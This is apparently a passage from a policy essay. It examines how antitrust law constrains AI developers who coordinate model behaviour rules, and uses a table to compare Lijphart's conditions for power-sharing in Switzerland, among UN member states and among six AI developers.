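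AI developers are unlikely to get a general antitrust exemption soon. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for one. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both an exemption and new regulations. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), he describes this as his personal opinion and explains that such regulations could protect established companies from new competitors.

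Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption for companies that coordinate the release of new abilities. Many thought government guidance would help. One suggested working through a standard-setting organisation, while another warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

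One contributor to the Chamber's survey cited a 1978 Supreme Court case that is relevant to behaviour rules. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price while clients were choosing an engineer, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could probably share a test that detects help with biological weapons. They would have more trouble defending an agreement not to offer erotica to adults, since some customers want it and one company might otherwise supply it.

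A mutual veto would be riskier still. If Google could block a change to OpenAI's behaviour document, it would control part of a competitor's product. American law probably leaves developers free to discuss standards and adopt them separately, but makes it dangerous to adopt the veto that protects minorities in Lijphart's model. Antitrust law does give users some protection as customers. A court could award the four consumers money or stop a slowdown, but it would not give Muslims or Christians a seat in the negotiations.

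### The nine conditions in three settings

In this table, the segments for Switzerland are religious groups (including people without a religion), because many disputes over a model's rules concern religion and morals. The segments for the other settings are UN member states and the six signatories. The ratings are judgements about a hypothetical bargain over a behaviour document.

| Condition | Switzerland, by religion | UN member states | Six developers |
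|---|---|---|---|
| No majority segment | **Favourable:** the largest group has little more than a third of the population | **Favourable:** no state has a fifth of the world's people | **Favourable:** no company could outvote the other five |
| Segments of equal size | **Mixed:** Catholics and people without a religion are close in number, but Muslims are about 6 per cent | **Unfavourable:** India has over 100,000 times as many people as Tuvalu | **Mixed:** all are large, but the others depend on Nvidia's chips to differing degrees |
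| Small number of segments | **Favourable:** three large groups and several small ones | **Unfavourable:** 193 states | **Favourable:** six companies form only 15 pairs |
| Small population | **Favourable:** about nine million people | **Unfavourable:** more than eight billion people | **Mixed:** the leaders know one another, but their models raise disputes worldwide |
| External threats | **Mixed:** some fear dependence on foreign AI, but many people like using it | **Mixed:** uncontrolled AI threatens all states, but they also fear one another | **Mixed:** they share a regulator, but each can seek its favour |
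| Overarching loyalties | **Favourable:** people of different religions share a strong national identity | **Unfavourable:** loyalty to humanity seldom outweighs national interest | **Unfavourable:** they compete for the same customers and staff |
| Socio-economic equality | **Mixed:** the large groups are similar, but many Muslims come from poorer immigrant families | **Unfavourable:** the gaps between states are enormous | **Favourable:** all can afford lawyers and experts |
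| Geographical concentration | **Mixed:** some cantons are traditionally Catholic or Protestant, but cities are mixed | **Favourable:** each state governs a territory | **Undefined:** companies have products rather than territories |
| Tradition of accommodation | **Favourable:** the large parties have long governed together | **Mixed:** diplomacy is old, but the United States resists a UN role in AI | **Mixed:** some have worked together on safety since 2023, but they remain fierce rivals |

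Switzerland has five favourable ratings and no unfavourable ones. The developers have three favourable and one unfavourable, and the states have two favourable and five unfavourable. Worldwide users have only one clearly favourable condition, the absence of a majority.

The Swiss result depends partly on the choice of religion to define the segments. If language defined them instead, German-speakers would be a majority of more than 60 per cent, so Switzerland would rate poorly on the balance among segments. It would rate better on geography and equality, because each language has its own region and the economic gaps between them are modest. Six of the eight ratings would still be favourable, but one of the two unfavourable ones would be on a condition that Lijphart ranked among the two most important. The German-speaking majority is less threatening than its size suggests, since religion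 and canton divide it, much as caste and language divide India's Hindus.

Switzerland also has a state, which Lijphart took for granted. Parliament could give groups a legal right to take part in writing the charter, and the universities could not simply withdraw it. The six developers have no authority above them to protect users' place in a bargain, and each company could abandon the accord without breaking a law. But an agreement among the developers would reach far more people within weeks than a Swiss law ever could.

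A developer could not get the advantages of both settings by adopting the Swiss charter for all its users. Swiss Catholics might accept a compromise because they trust Swiss institutions and got something in return, but Nigerian Catholics would have had no part in those institutions or that bargain. Even within Switzerland, more than a quarter of residents are not citizens and could not vote in a national referendum on the rules for a model they use.
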